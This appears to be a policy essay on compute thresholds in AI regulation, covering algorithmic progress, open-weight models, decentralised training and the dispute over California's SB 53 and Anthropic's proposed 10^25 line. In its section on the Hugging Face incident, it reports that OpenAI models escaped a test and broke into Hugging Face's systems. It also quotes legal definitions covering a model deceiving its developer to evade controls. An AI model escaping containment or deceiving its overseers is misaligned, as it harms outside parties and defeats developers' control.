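If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate nearly that rate. Their estimate was that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, but the range was wide, from five to fourteen months.

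The table applies their range to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. It assumes 30% utilisation and no improvement in chips.

| Who | Operations available | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with 4,300 H100s for 90 days | 10^25 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Laboratory with eight H100s for a year | 7.5 × 10^22 | 4.3 years | 6.9 years | 12 years |
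| Owner of one RTX 5090 for a year | 2 × 10^21 | 6.5 years | 10 years | 18 years |

Faster chips would shorten all of these times, but the laboratory and the home user may still wait longer than estimated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. Using small experiments and the published literature, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Someone with eight chips therefore gains much less from such progress than someone with 40,000.

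The formula does not show that narrow models are safe, since they may never have needed 10^26 operations to be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example of a small-scale use that could pose major risks.

### Models that anyone can download

A home user can run a capable model that someone else has published instead of spending ten years training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. On several standard benchmarks, the models that fit on the card matched the scores the best models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use could be somewhat longer.

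Even if the true lag is twice as long, this is by far the fastest way for capability to reach people at home. A threshold on training doesn't necessarily stop it. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model small enough to run on such a card, on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this run needed roughly 6 × 32.8 billion × 36 trillion, or 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European Union's line for systemic risk.

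A gaming card limits how much its owner can do with the model. It can answer one person's questions, but running thousands of copies at once still takes a data centre. This limit matters much more for a mass campaign of fraud or hacking than for designing a weapon, where one good answer might be enough.

Controls on home computers would be a poor remedy, since they would have to cover every gaming card to stop a few misuses. The developer's decision to publish the model is the one that matters, and a government can regulate it without regulating the people who download the model. But the developer may also be below the line, as the Qwen example shows, or in another country.

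### Training across many sites

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered it infeasible to train frontier models on many small, scattered groups of chips. The chips in a cluster constantly exchange updates over fast links, and home and office internet connections are far slower. Researchers have since found ways to compress these updates and exchange them less often.

Contributors trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 its developers described the run as the largest of this kind so far. It used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 0.05% of the nearly 10^27 reported for GPT-6 Astra. The contributors used servers with data-centre chips, so the run is better evidence of what small companies can do together than of what owners of gaming computers can do.

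The gap between decentralised and frontier training runs has been closing. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in five or six years. It probably won't catch up that soon, because fast growth is easier from a tiny base, and later runs would have to attract thousands of times as many chips from people who could use them for something else.

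In their 2024 report, Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A law could adopt that definition, although a regulator would find it harder to apply than a limit on one building.

### What a head start is worth

Sastry and his co-authors reply that better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute, so the highest capabilities should still appear first in the largest clusters. Rules on those clusters then delay the spread of the same capabilities, and governments and companies can use the governed compute to build defences in the meantime.

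This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as with a decisive military advantage, small users who are always a year or two behind pose little threat. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because a better model exists elsewhere. In that case, the delay helps only if someone has finished a defence by the time small users catch up.

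Cybersecurity is the most promising case. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software with frontier AI, and a California Assembly hearing paper cites it in discussing how AI is changing cyber defence. A strong model can find a flaw before weaker models can exploit it, and the software's owner can often distribute a fix within days. Vaccines and better ventilation take years, so a lag of 6 to 12 months is much less useful against biological threats.

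### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The reply also assumes that training compute is a good guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, cast doubt on this on 4 December 2026, when he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

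According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. So Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the later stages.

There may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. He suggests 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and thinks that techniques introduced in 2026 have since cut the compute needed to about a third. If so, a new model as good as Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations, which is California's line. This is an outsider's guess, but it suggests that little margin may be left.

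Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with under 10^26 operations, so they fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a company only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

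Anthropic wants governments to be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* explains. The consequences would be more serious than under SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. In October he attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed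 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models and warned that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers, since Sacks is describing the largest runs and McCandlish is describing most of one company's models. But McCandlish's figure weakens Sacks's argument, because a model can evidently be at or near the frontier with a tenth of the compute that Sacks associates with the frontier. McCandlish also expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures.

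The company-size tests answer much of the objection about small firms. A start-up that spends $26 million on a 10^25 run and earns $50 million a year would be outside Anthropic's framework, as would any independent developer. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the bill keeps both tests, Sacks's objection depends on the word "eventually". A fixed revenue threshold will cover more companies as the AI business grows, and some of them will be ordinary software firms with one successful AI product.

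Critics on the other side found the same draft too weak, despite its low threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 line. Judging by the law's wording, though, its definition of a reportable incident alone would probably have excluded the break-in.

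A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines in four ways:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

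A break-in that injures nobody does not meet the two definitions that require death or injury, however much compute the model used. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining definition covers deception, and officials would have to decide whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was meant to provoke deception.

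McCandlish's explanation may also be true. Each definition concerns a frontier model, so if the models at OpenAI had used fewer than 10^26 operations, no incident involving them would have counted. Lowering the line to 10^25 would have removed that obstacle, but California would also need to make serious escapes reportable even if they haven't hurt anyone.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the 2024 report on compute with eighteen others. Its proposals include broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework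 is getting even stronger*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature, starting in January, on the recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

Broader reporting needn't affect small users, but another recommendation, that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", might. If legislators took that literally, a three-person start-up would need independent testing. They could avoid this by keeping a compute threshold for the expensive duties.

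### Moving the line or replacing it

The simplest remedy is to review thresholds regularly, as Sastry and his co-authors recommend. At the central estimate above, a year's delay lets a developer get the same capability with about a third of the compute. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change. Before passing SB 53, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a frontier model (California Assembly, 2025). Elected legislators therefore keep control over who has to comply, but they may act too slowly.

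A review also has to decide whether to raise or lower the line. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading companies. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about this, and more frequent reviews would not settle the disagreement. The line should follow the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, since those are what justify control in advance. That probably means lowering it over time, at least until defences make an old capability less dangerous.

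Covering companies instead of individual models catches a large developer whose best model falls just below the line. Anthropic's spending test also catches a rich company that has no sales yet, which SB 53's revenue test misses. A company test would still miss a small developer with an unusually dangerous narrow model. It would also need to apply to every powerful model a covered company makes, or the company could have an escape like the one at Hugging Face with a model the rules don't cover.

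Regulating models by capability targets the danger directly. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, argued that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad. Under a capability test, a small model that helps people design malware would get scrutiny, while a larger one that only analyses business data might not. Anthropic also foresees a capability threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

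The difficulty for the exemption is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. If every developer had to prove its model was harmless, small developers would bear the burden the exemption was meant to spare them. There is also no agreed measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A workable compromise would use compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what else they must do. Narrow biological models would still need a separate rule.

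The most drastic option is to set the line much lower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, governments would register every cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power and move it to a monitored facility. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a limit on hardware alone would lose its effect as training became more efficient.

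This line is about 2,700 times lower than the 43,000 H100s that would reach SB 53's threshold in 90 days. A home user would still be exempt, since 16 H100s equal about 75 RTX 5090s in 16-bit training. The laboratory with eight H100s would also be exempt, but replacing them with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have the computing power of about 18 H100s, would put it over the limit. The treaty would therefore extend regulation to university departments, hospitals and engineering firms with their own AI servers, small cloud companies, and start-ups that rent 17 H100s for around $34,000 a month.

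A lower threshold would also apply to many organisations that only run models, because running one copy of a frontier model may take a few dozen chips. Inspectors would have to distinguish running models from training them, which would intrude on these organisations' privacy. But governments could detect far smaller projects and stop new models like Qwen3-32B, whose training run used seven times the compute limit in the proposed ban. They could not recall copies people have already downloaded.
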